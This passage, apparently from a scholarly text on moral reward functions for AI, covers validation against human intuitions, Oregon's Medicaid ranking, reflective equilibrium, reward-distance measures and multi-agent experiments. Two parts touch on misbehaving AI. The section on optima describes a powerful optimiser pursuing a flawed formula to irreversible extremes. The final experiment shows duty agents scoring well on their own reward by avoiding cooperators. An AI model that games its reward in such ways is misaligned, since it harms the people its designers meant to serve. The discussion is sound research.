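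The people and the cases may also be unrepresentative. Nurses, visitors to a website and people in a Dutch laboratory may have different intuitions from everyone else. Few people ever have to decide whom a car should hit. Weighting the answers to match the wider population can correct for things like age and country, but not for asking about the wrong cases.

Disagreement among respondents limits how high a function can score, as in the nurses' case. Some researchers avoid this by comparing a function only with the majority's verdict, but then a case with a 51% majority counts as much as one with 92%. It seems better to report the function's score next to the best score any function could achieve on the same answers.

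### Free parameters and held-out cases

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any set of answers. The life-counting function gives a different answer from most nurses about pushing the man and about the vaccine trial. If a designer adds a large penalty for each, the function matches all four majority verdicts. But the designer chose each penalty to fix one mismatch, so the perfect score is no evidence for the function.

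The standard remedy is to fit the parameters to people's answers on some cases, then score the function on the others. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to eight scenarios and tested it on the remaining five, but these were the same kind of scenario and were judged by the same people. Good predictions therefore show that the model captures these people's views about car crashes, but not that it would work for medicine. A designer who fitted the penalty for pushing to the trolley cases and then tested the function on the vaccine trial would have found the second mismatch.

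A stricter test is to fix the parameters in advance. For example, in the section on duties, helping someone took 1 point from the helper and gave the other person 5, and universalisation alone favoured helping only if κ was above 0.2. The estimate of 0.10 from the 18 games is below this threshold, and envy makes helping even less attractive, so the fitted formula predicts that a typical person will not help. If most people did help, the formula would have failed the test, even if κ were raised afterwards to fit their choices.

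The rule "save the most lives" has no parameters to adjust, so every answer people give tests it. A prioritarian function with an unspecified curve is harder to refute, because a designer can try different curves until one fits people's answers.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A function can also match people's verdicts for reasons they would reject. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models. It used 500 short moral cases from the ETHICS dataset, 100 each on everyday morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and seven language models answered the same questions. For the first three areas, the people and models also picked their reasons from a list.

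Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. The reported kappas, between 0.849 and 0.857, look too high. Every question had two possible answers, and if those were about equally common, 88.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The higher figures probably come from pooling the answers to all five types of question, which lowers the estimate of chance agreement.

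The reasons matched much less well. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two respondents shared by the number of different reasons they gave in total. For example, if one person chose harm and disrespect and another chose harm and a broken promise, the overlap would be 1/3.

| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Among the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
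| Moral principles, everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Moral principles, cases about duties | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

The lowest figure, 0.235, is only slightly below the level at which people agreed with each other. More notably, the leading models agreed strongly with one another and differed consistently from people in the kinds of reasons they gave. When judging excuses for not doing a duty, people most often called the excuse irrelevant (38% of their answers), while the leading models most often called it morally wrong (57%). In one case, someone says that they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft.

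Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' stated reasons may not have produced their verdicts. The human sample is also very small, and its members share a broadly Central European background. Still, the study shows that a score based on verdicts can miss differences in reasons.

The same problem affects explicit reward functions, although their grounds are easier to inspect. One function might penalize lying itself, while another penalizes only the distress of people who discover they were lied to. The two could give the same verdict on every lie that comes to light. To find out which is closer to people's reasons, a researcher would have to ask them about a lie that nobody will ever discover.

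## Deciding what to revise when a calculation and an intuition conflict

If a moral reward function conflicts with people's intuition about a case, the fault may lie in the principle, in its formula or parameters, in the description of the case, or in the intuition itself. People have blamed each of these in the Transplant case. Some reject the principle of saving the most lives, some add a penalty for killing to the formula, some doubt that the operation could stay secret, and some distrust the intuition.

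A designer can check the parameters and the description of the case with fairly little effort. If the verdict changes when a parameter moves within its plausible range, the principle has no definite verdict on the case yet. If a more accurate description removes the disagreement, the principle and the intuition never conflicted. Errors in the survey data can also create the appearance of a conflict. If the disagreement remains after these checks, someone has to choose between the principle and the intuition.

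### Oregon's list of medical treatments

In 1989, Oregon's legislature created a commission to rank medical treatments by importance. The state wanted to offer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more people, and to pay for this by covering only the treatments above a line on the list. The commission's first ranking used cost-effectiveness:

$$\text{cost per healthy year} = \frac{\text{cost of treatment}}{\text{benefit} \times \text{years it lasts}}$$

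A benefit of 1 is the difference between death and full health. Doctors estimated the outcomes of treatment, and a survey of 1,001 Oregonians rated how bad various symptoms and limitations are. The physician David Hadorn published some of the results in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

| Treatment | Cost | Benefit | Years | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 |
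| Capping a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Splint for a jaw disorder | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

Without surgery, an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) or appendicitis can kill. The formula ranked both operations next to minor care because minor care was so cheap. For the price of one ectopic pregnancy operation, the state could cap 105 teeth, and by these figures either use of the money would produce about 34 healthy years.

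DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the ranking, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that it conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. *Priority setting in health care* instead attributes the change of method to a public outcry. People have since disagreed about what went wrong.

Hadorn blamed the principle of cost-effectiveness for leaving out the "rule of rescue", a felt duty to save people in imminent danger of death whatever the cost. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* recounts that the ethicist Albert Jonsen, who coined the term in 1986, thought this duty could grow into a compulsion "more instinctive than rational". DiPrete and Coffman argue that the formula measured the cost of remedying a condition but could not account for how important the condition was to treat. This is not quite right, since the formula gave the operation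 for ectopic pregnancy about 106 times the benefit of a tooth cap. It lacked any weighting in favor of one large benefit over many small ones.

Others blamed the inputs. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, found that the 1990 list had a rank correlation of 0.99 with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data but −0.08 with published estimates. The commission had therefore applied its formula correctly, but to data that did not match published estimates. For tooth capping, a benefit of 0.08 means that four years with a bad tooth are as bad as losing almost four months of life. If the benefit were 0.01, capping would cost $953 per healthy year and rank far below the surgery, even though the principle had not changed.

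Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, tested whether the intuition was partly at fault. They asked 70 people online to rate how much good 16 treatments did, taking the stated cost into account. They then showed each person a ranking computed from their own ratings and invited corrections. The 47 people who made corrections tended to move expensive treatments up, although the list still displayed the costs. Baron and Ubel attribute this to people focusing on the benefit for each patient when they look at a list, and neglecting how many patients the same money could treat. The effect was weak (an average correlation of 0.11 between cost and moving up), so it can hardly explain the unanimous rejection in Oregon.

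They also suspected the ratings. In an earlier study, people rated life with a small, almost painless cyst on the hand at 92 on a scale from death (0) to perfect health (100). This makes the cyst 8% as bad as death, which few people would believe on reflection. The tooth was also rated 8 points below perfect health in Oregon's data.

The commission dropped the formula. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, with treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery at the top, and ordered them within each category by effectiveness and cost. Commissioners then moved individual treatments "by hand". In 1991 the legislature agreed to fund the first 587 of the 709 treatments on the new list (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Federal lawyers thought the public survey might reflect prejudice against people with disabilities, so they made the commission revise the list again without the survey results.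 The commissioners' own judgement then mattered more.

In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, with a weight for each category of care and points for things like suffering and effects on other people. Cost now only breaks ties. According to the State of Oregon, commissioners adjusted fewer than 5% of the lines by hand under this method, compared with over 70% under the previous one. This makes the list easier to explain, but it is weak evidence for the formula, because the same commission chose the weights. (The state has since planned to phase the list out from January 2027, according to COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025).)

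### A tax on height

*The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2010) starts from a standard utilitarian argument about tax. An extra dollar adds less to the welfare of someone who already has a lot, so total welfare rises when the government moves money from people who can earn more to people who can earn less. But the government cannot see earning ability, and taxing income discourages work. Any visible, unchangeable trait that goes with high wages is therefore a useful basis for tax, and height is such a trait.

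They used data on 1,738 white American men in their thirties. Men of 73 inches or more earned 16% more per hour than men of 69 inches or less. The utilitarian optimum evens out what the groups consume:

| Group | Average income | Average consumption | Tax on an income of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | $36,693 | $41,603 | $1,411 |
| Medium | $43,032 | $41,407 | $5,444 |
| Tall | $44,489 | $41,319 | $5,976 |

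Mankiw and Weinzierl calculate a utilitarian height tax under which a tall man earning $50,000 would pay $4,565 more than a short man with the same income. They write that most people "either recoil from it or are amused by it", though they did not survey anyone.

Changing the parameters does not remove the result. The average transfer to short men stayed between 12.8% and 14.0% of their income under different assumptions about how quickly extra money loses its value, and ranged from 11.2% to 31.7% under different assumptions about how strongly people respond to taxes. Replacing the total with a prioritarian formula would not remove the result either, because any formula that gives extra weight to the badly off would also lead to a tax on height.

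Some people might dispute the model's description of the case. It leaves out the possibility that parents would raise their children less healthily to keep them short. It also leaves out politics, including the risk that a height tax would lead to taxes on other personal traits. Mankiw and Weinzierl doubt that it would, because tax systems already take account of children, marriage and disability. They also point out that a height tax resembles disability insurance, with short people as the claimants. Someone who accepts the insurance but rejects the height tax has to explain how they differ.

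The most natural answer is horizontal equity, the principle that the state should treat equals equally. Two men with the same ability to earn would pay different taxes because one belongs to a group that earns more on average. Utilitarianism gives horizontal equity no weight of its own. The economist Louis Kaplow replies that it is hard to see why a society should give up gains for its average member to protect equal treatment within an arbitrarily defined group. Libertarians reject the whole framework because they object to this kind of redistribution in any case.

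Mankiw and Weinzierl leave the choice to the reader, who must either accept the height tax or reject, or at least substantially amend, the utilitarian approach. Weinzierl later chose to amend it. In a 2012 paper, he proposed combining the utilitarian aim with the older principle of equal sacrifice, which holds that taxes should impose the same loss of welfare on everyone. This combination would explain why governments redistribute income but make little use of traits like height when setting taxes.

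### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit described the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 1,000 billion. A world of 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, has the same total, so by the total formula, adding one more such person would make it better than the first world. Most people think the larger world would be much worse.

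Rejecting the total does not end the problem, because Parfit reached nearly the same conclusion without it. His argument, the mere addition paradox, compares three populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 1,500 |
| B | 20 billion at 80 | 1,600 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. So B should be better than A. Repeating these steps leads to ever larger populations with ever lower welfare per person, and eventually to the conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than A. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+,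 or that "at least as good as" is transitive.

Each of the four possible faults has defenders here. Parfit blamed the principle and hoped to find a better one, which he called Theory X, but did not find it. He later suggested that some of these populations are only imprecisely comparable, which blocks the last step. Others add a critical level to the formula, but with a level of 3, enough lives just above 3 still outweigh any number of excellent ones.

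The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that if most ordinary lives are only slightly better than nothing, a vast population of such people would look much like our own world, not a nightmare. Michael Huemer, among others, distrusts the intuition against such a population, because people cannot imagine a trillion lives and may react to them much as they would to a billion. A 2021 joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argues that an acceptable theory need not avoid the conclusion. Not all of them accepted it, but they objected to using a single intuition, however strong, to decide which theories deserved study.

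### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known general method for such conflicts is reflective equilibrium, which permits changes on both sides. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955 for rules of inference. We amend a rule if it allows an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls applied the method to justice in 1971 and named it.

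The argument for reflective equilibrium has two premises: no moral belief is so secure that nothing could count against it, and beliefs gain support from fitting together. If both are true, someone facing a conflict should make whichever change leaves the whole set of beliefs most coherent. Rawls added that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him, so a commitment to treating equals equally can count as a judgement, just like a verdict on Transplant.

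Richard Brandt objected that the method is too conservative, because a person who starts with prejudices can make them consistent and still be prejudiced. In 1979, Norman Daniels answered by widening the method to include background theories, such as accounts of what a person is or how societies work. These theories provide partly non-moral reasons to revise judgements. In the Oregon case, the background would include Baron and Ubel's psychology, which would count somewhat against the commissioners' reaction. But assessing background theories also takes judgement, and two careful people may still reach different equilibria.

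### Scoring an equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. A person has a set of commitments (the sentences they accept) and a theory (a set of principles). The model scores the pair on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

$$\text{Account} = 1 - \Big(\frac{c + u + 0.3\,e}{N}\Big)^2 \qquad \text{Systematicity} = 1 - \Big(\frac{p-1}{m}\Big)^2 \qquad \text{Faithfulness} = 1 - \Big(\frac{l}{N}\Big)^2$$

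*N* is the number of sentences under discussion, not counting negations. For account, *c* is the number of commitments the theory contradicts, *u* is the number it leaves unexplained, and *e* is the number of its implications the person has not accepted. For systematicity, *p* is the number of principles and *m* is the number of sentences that follow from them. For faithfulness, *l* is the number of original commitments the person has given up. In the main examples, the total score weights account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10.

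One of their examples works as follows. Principle P implies judgements *a*, *b* and *c* and rules out *d*. Principle Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* and rules out *b*. Someone starts out accepting Q, *a*, *b* and *c*, which is inconsistent because Q rules out *b*. These are three places the person could end up, assuming that they accept whatever else their theory implies:

| Final position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
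|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt P and give up Q | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Adopt P as the theory but go on believing Q | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Adopt Q as the theory and give up *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

Giving up Q scores highest in the model, because it sacrifices one original belief while keeping Q sacrifices two. If faithfulness had more weight than account, the best of the three options would be to keep believing Q despite the contradiction. So whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative depends on the weights, which is how Beisbart and colleagues reply to Brandt. Later simulations support this reply, since the model did better than more conservative procedures when account and systematicity had most of the weight.

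The systematicity score also reflects the problem with adding a separate penalty for every mismatch. A set of four principles that each cover one case scores 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44, while a single principle that covers all four cases scores 1.

A person in the model reaches an equilibrium by repeatedly choosing the best theory for their current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, until nothing changes. In 500 simulations from random starting points, 95% ended at the highest possible score. Of these, 75% were full equilibria, in which the theory implied all the person's commitments and nothing else. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) have since compared four variants of the model over a much wider range of weights and starting points.

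The model counts every commitment equally, so a firm conviction that slavery is wrong has no more weight than a hunch about queues. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and note that weights would be easy to add. The model can also produce ties. Someone who starts with *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* but neither principle has to give up two judgements to adopt either P or Q, so the program picks one of the principles at random. Two designers with the same intuitions and standards could therefore build reward functions that differ on *b* and *d*.

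### Discounting intuitions because of their origin

If an intuition comes from an unreliable source, it should have less weight in any such balance. Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), makes this argument about the trolley problem, using brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues. In those scans, dilemmas like pushing the man off the bridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like turning the switch. The argument runs roughly like this:

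1. The aversion to pushing is an emotional response to harming someone up close.
2. Humans evolved this response because, for most of their history, they could only harm each other up close.
3. Whether a killing happens up close or at a distance makes no moral difference.
4. The aversion is therefore no reason to think that pushing is worse than turning the switch.

Greene's later experiments support the first premise. Roughly twice as many people approved of sacrificing the man on the bridge when a switch dropped him through a trapdoor as when somebody pushed him. The nurses' answers also fit this, since most would turn the switch even when the man on the track was a means of stopping the trolley.

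Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans are irrelevant to the argument, because it depends on the third premise, a moral intuition that doesn't come from the scans. Berker also pointed out that evolution presumably shaped the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, so an evolutionary origin by itself would discredit the intuitions on both sides. Singer holds that this intuition is different because it rests on reason, but that claim needs its own argument.

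Berker seems right that no fact about the brain can replace the third premise. But many people who object to pushing the man also accept that premise, and Greene's experiments show that their verdicts are inconsistent with it, because the verdicts vary with something they consider irrelevant. A designer can look for this kind of inconsistency by changing one suspect feature of a case, asking people for their verdict, and then asking them whether the feature should matter. If they say no, the designer has good reason to give the original verdict less weight. If they say yes, the reward function should probably include that feature.

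### Whether facts about opinion can test a principle

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to any attempt to learn moral principles from data about people, on the grounds that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion. For example, the fact that many people find deception unethical does not establish that it is unethical.

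The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that machines ought to share our values no matter what, but facts about people cannot justify that premise either. Asking only unbiased people or experts does not solve the problem, because someone has to decide which judgements are biased, and in studies, professional ethicists have been about as vulnerable to irrelevant factors as anyone else. Kim and colleagues conclude that generating principles from such data would be "viciously circular", since the designer needs principles to evaluate the data.

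This objection is strong against treating a survey as the final authority, but weaker against treating it as evidence. A thermometer reading does not logically imply that a patient has a fever, but it supports that conclusion if we have some confidence in thermometers. Similarly, a survey can count against a principle if people's considered judgements about morality are somewhat reliable. That assumption is itself partly moral, and a researcher who tests a reward function against intuitions should state it. Someone who consults their own intuition is in a different position, because their premise is that the operation in Transplant is wrong, not that they believe it is wrong.

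Kim and colleagues also need a source for their own principles, which they say must be "independently justified", but they refer readers to the philosophical literature for the justification. If philosophers defend universalisation partly by showing that it gives plausible verdicts about theft and lying, then the principle still depends partly on intuitions. Kantians who derive it from the nature of rational agency would deny that they rely on intuitions in this way, but philosophers have long disputed whether that derivation works.

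### Optima that people would reject

Most of the tests so far compare a function with intuitions about ordinary options. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm ask what would happen if a very powerful machine found the option with the highest score. They imagine a genie that will reshape the world to fit whatever moral theory it receives, exactly as stated. To maximise pleasure, the genie might wire everyone's brain for constant pleasure. To minimise suffering, it could kill everyone painlessly. To satisfy desires, it might change people's desires, which may be easier than changing the world.

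Their argument generalises from such examples. People care about many different things, and a simple formula leaves some of them out. A powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever the formula leaves out for the slightest gain in what the formula counts. Suppose a unit of resources produces 3 points of pleasure if spent on a drug and 2 points if spent on time with friends. An optimiser rewarded only for pleasure will spend everything on the drug, even though friendship scored nearly as well and anyone comparing the two options would have noticed little wrong.

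This gives a designer a reason to test a function at its optimum as well as on typical cases. Someone who compared total welfare with people's judgements only in fixed-population cases would never encounter the repugnant conclusion. The same point also explains why Heitzig and Potham do not maximise fully.

The argument is incomplete, however, as a proof that every simple formula fails. It rests on a list of examples, and each one counts against a theory only if people's reaction to it is sound. The examples are remote and unfamiliar, and a debunker would trust intuitions least in such cases. A hedonist can say that people reject the life of constant pleasure because they are attached to the life they know. Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion is better supported as a warning about building such a machine, since even a hedonist might be wrong and the result could be irreversible. A more complicated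 formula does not remove the danger, because it may also leave something out.

### How independent a principled benchmark can be

People usually accept an axiom because it seems right, so a designer who derives a reward function from axioms and uses it to show where intuitions go wrong may not avoid these disputes. If one person accepts the Pareto principle for lotteries because it seems right, and another rejects one of its consequences because it seems wrong, their intuitions conflict. The theorem that derives the consequence from the principle doesn't show which intuition to revise.

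Some philosophers trust general intuitions more because they think details such as physical closeness cannot distort them. But people often accept a general claim without having thought about what it implies. Horne and colleagues' participants agreed less with the principle of saving the most lives after judging a single case, which suggests that they had little basis for their earlier agreement.

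Independence from intuitions also comes in degrees, and it depends partly on a function's history. Economists developed the utilitarian theory of income tax between the 1940s and the 1970s, and nobody chose its assumptions with height in mind, so its clash with intuitions about height was a real test, and agreement would have been real support. Oregon's commissioners, by contrast, chose their 2006 weights after 15 years of correcting lists by hand, so those weights were less independent of their intuitions. Open parameters, such as those in Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, also weaken a benchmark if a designer can set them after seeing the verdicts.

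A benchmark built only from intuitions can still show that some of them are inconsistent. The mere addition paradox does this without assuming that any theory is correct. So did Baron and Ubel's study, in which people wanted to change rankings that were based on their own ratings. Neither result shows which judgement is mistaken, but in both cases people must give up at least one.

We can also use a reward function to calculate how much is lost by following an intuition. Mankiw and Weinzierl calculate that taxing height would be worth as much as an extra 0.19% of national income, or about $24 billion in the United States in 2008. Someone who rejects the tax for the sake of horizontal equity accepts that loss, which many people would probably consider reasonable. Suppose an Oregon commissioner would still choose one operation for an ectopic pregnancy over capping 1,000 teeth. Using the formula's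 figures for the operation, a cap would have to be worth less than about 12 days of healthy life to justify that choice, but the survey ratings made it worth 117. The commissioner can reject the ratings, or can hold that many small benefits never add up to one large one. These answers lead to different reward functions, and the choice alone doesn't show which one the commissioner believes.

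## Comparing and combining rival moral reward functions

When several moral reward functions remain after testing, a designer needs to know how much they differ in practice and what an agent should do if nobody can settle which one is right. Comparing their raw scores is a poor way to answer either question. If a utilitarian function gives an act 50 points and a duty-based one gives it −1, that doesn't mean the case for the act is 50 times as strong as the case against it.

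### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Functions that look different may rank policies in exactly the same way. In the floodgate example, an agent can divert a flood onto Dana at once to save five others, wait and divert it later, or wait and hold. By total welfare, these policies are worth 45, 35.5 and 25. Several changes to the rewards leave their order intact:

- **Scale.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies all three values by it.
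- **Zero point.** Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds the same amount to every policy, provided that all runs are equally long. Waiting takes an extra step here, so the designer would first have to add an empty step to the shorter runs.
- **Potential shaping.** The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Suppose the state in which the agent has waited and the water is still rising has a potential of 20, and all other states have 0. Without discounting, the agent gains 20 points on entering that state and loses 20 on leaving it, whatever it does there. The function now seems to reward a worsening flood, but no policy's value has changed.
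- **Redistribution.** If the reward depends on the outcome, only its average matters. An early diversion works 90% of the time, so paying 50 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to paying 45 for the attempt.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution.

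Redistribution can hide a moral difference. A function that rewards saving lives is consequentialist, while one that rewards attempting a rescue is closer to duty-based. The two are equivalent only while the gate works 90% of the time. If its reliability fell to 50%, an early diversion would be worth 25 under the first function and still 45 under the second.

### Distances between reward functions

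Training an agent on each of two reward functions and comparing what the agents do can miss a disagreement between the functions, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose one function ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and another ranks them A, C, B. Both agents choose A, and their behavior differs only when A is unavailable.

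Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the functions directly. Its first step removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where *S* and *S′* are random states and *A* is a random action. Raising a state's potential changes the reward and the averages by opposite amounts, so every shaped version of a function gives the same result. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions' adjusted rewards over some collection of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

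$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In one example, two reward functions have the same best route across a small grid as long as the agent moves reliably. If the agent may slip, the best route under one of them is a detour that loses 1 point but avoids the risk of losing 4. The EPIC distance between the functions is 0.27. Two moral reward functions could similarly rank the same action highest whenever outcomes are certain but different actions highest when outcomes are uncertain.

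The distance between two reward functions depends on which transitions the designer includes. Total and average welfare have a distance of 0 on any collection in which the population is fixed, because the average is then the total divided by a constant. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a function called Mirage, which matched the true reward in a maze except for a large bonus in one rarely visited spot. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the transitions came from random movement and almost 0 when they came from an expert. The distance was 0.397 when they came from a mixture of the two, which explored more of the maze. Agents trained on Mirage had a return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

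*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned functions on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. This matters less for an explicit moral function, whose formula gives a definite value wherever it applies. But a disagreement between two functions about events that cannot happen should still count for little.

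Skalse and colleagues propose STARC distances, which use the environment's actual transition probabilities. They remove redistribution as well as shaping, rescale both functions to the same size and measure the remaining difference. The distance is 0 exactly when the functions rank all policies alike. A small distance guarantees that following the wrong function can lose only a small share of the range between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. EPIC provides neither guarantee.

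Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated reward functions in small environments. They tested how well each distance measure predicted the loss from following one function's best policy when the other was correct. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. In a larger environment, where they had to estimate distances from samples, the estimate for two equivalent functions was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the functions in the expected order, so in complex settings these distances seem better for ranking rivals than for measuring how far apart they are.

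### Scoring each best policy under the other functions

A designer can see where two reward functions disagree, and how much the best policy under one loses by the other's standard, by scoring each function's best policy under all the others. A single distance does not show this. The table below rescales each function so that the worst of the three floodgate policies scores 0 and the best scores 100, which removes differences of scale and zero point. The functions are total welfare, total welfare minus 25 points for any diversion, and the expected welfare of whoever ends up worst off.

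| Policy | Best under | Total welfare | Total with penalty | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert now | Total welfare | 100 | 29 | 0 |
| Wait, then divert | Expected minimum (tied) | 53 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait, then hold | Total with penalty; expected minimum (tied) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The losses are asymmetrical. The best policy for total welfare still scores 29 points under the function with the penalty, while the best policy under that function is the worst for total welfare. The table also shows that two policies tie for best under maximin, although the choice between them matters a great deal under the other functions. Rescaling can exaggerate small differences, however. Before rescaling, the policies' values span only 7 points under the function with the penalty and 20 under total welfare, but both ranges become 100.

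### Moral agents in three games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's experiment in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is a model for comparing moral reward functions. They trained a selfish agent, rewarded with its own payoff, and five moral agents. Four of the moral agents used the rewards from the first section, with ξ set to 5. The utilitarian agent received the sum of both players' payoffs, the duty agent received −5 for defecting on someone who had just cooperated, the equality agent received 1 minus the ratio of the payoff gap to the payoff sum, and the kindness agent received 5 for cooperating. The fifth, a mixed agent, received half the equality reward plus 0.5 for cooperating.

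Every type of agent played every type, including its own, in three games. Each pairing had 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. The agents learned by Q-learning and could see both players' previous moves. They first moved at random and gradually stopped experimenting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish player does better by defecting only if the other cooperates, and in the Stag Hunt, only if the other defects.

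| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | A selfish agent exploits a utilitarian, duty, kindness or mixed agent | Two equality agents both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the defector, 1 for the other | 2 each | 100% of runs | 50% of runs |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 each | 5 for the defector, 2 for the other | 1 each | 56–57% | 40% |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | 4 for the defector, 1 for the other | 2 each | up to 43% | 48% |

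The utilitarian, duty, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with each other, and selfish agents often exploited them. Selfish agents exploited the duty agent too, even though its rule allowed it to defect against an agent that had just defected. Its reward in that situation was 0 whether it cooperated or defected, so it had no incentive to protect itself.

The mixed agent behaved just like the kindness agent because its reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma is higher for cooperating than for defecting, whether the opponent cooperates (1 versus 0.2) or defects (0.7 versus 0.5). Applying only EPIC's second step to the four possible outcomes of one round, weighted equally, gives a distance of 0.27 between the mixed and kindness rewards and 0.49 between the mixed and equality rewards. The distance between the utilitarian and kindness rewards is 0.38, although those two agents also behaved alike.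 In these games, they never had to choose between being kind and increasing the total.

#### Total, equality and minimum

Tennant and colleagues scored each pair by its total payoff, its equality and the payoff of whichever player did worse, all added up over the rounds. If pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma had behaved throughout as they did at the end, they would have had these scores:

| Pair | Behaviour | Total | Equality | Minimum |
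|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the utilitarian, duty, kindness and mixed agents | Both cooperate | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| One of these agents and a selfish agent | The selfish agent exploits the other | 50,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| An equality agent and a selfish agent | Both defect | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The utilitarian agent let a selfish agent exploit it, and whether that was a fault depends on the measure. It did the right thing if the measure is total payoff, because defecting in return would have lowered the total by 10,000. If the measure is equality or the minimum payoff, it should have defected.

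The equality agent achieved high equality against the selfish agent, but less equality overall than the other moral agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it exploited each of the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that it had not finished learning, and that it slowly came to cooperate in longer runs. Its reward is hard to learn from because, while the other player is still moving at random, cooperating and defecting both earn it 0.7 on average. At the same stage, a utilitarian agent averages 5.5 for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting. The equality agent's results therefore partly reflect how quickly one algorithm learns, which limits what they show about equality as a principle.

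The selfish agents' results probably have the same flaw. A selfish agent that had finished learning would always exploit a partner who always cooperates in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where exploiting earns 5 and cooperating earns 4, but never in the Stag Hunt, where those payoffs are reversed. Against a partner who moves at random, however, both moves earn 3 on average in both games, so the agents may have settled into either habit early on. The differences between games in the table are therefore weaker evidence about moral rewards than they seem.

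#### Choosing partners

In a follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents in each population and let them choose whom to play in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They added four antisocial types of agent, such as one that gets a reward for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

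The duty agents learned to choose antisocial partners because their reward penalises them only for defecting on a cooperator, and the safest way to avoid that penalty is never to meet one. Their partners exploited them, leaving them with the lowest game payoffs of any type. They still scored highly on their own moral reward, so the design would look successful if judged by that reward alone. The antisocial agents did especially well in the population with a majority of duty agents, because so many duty agents chose them as partners.

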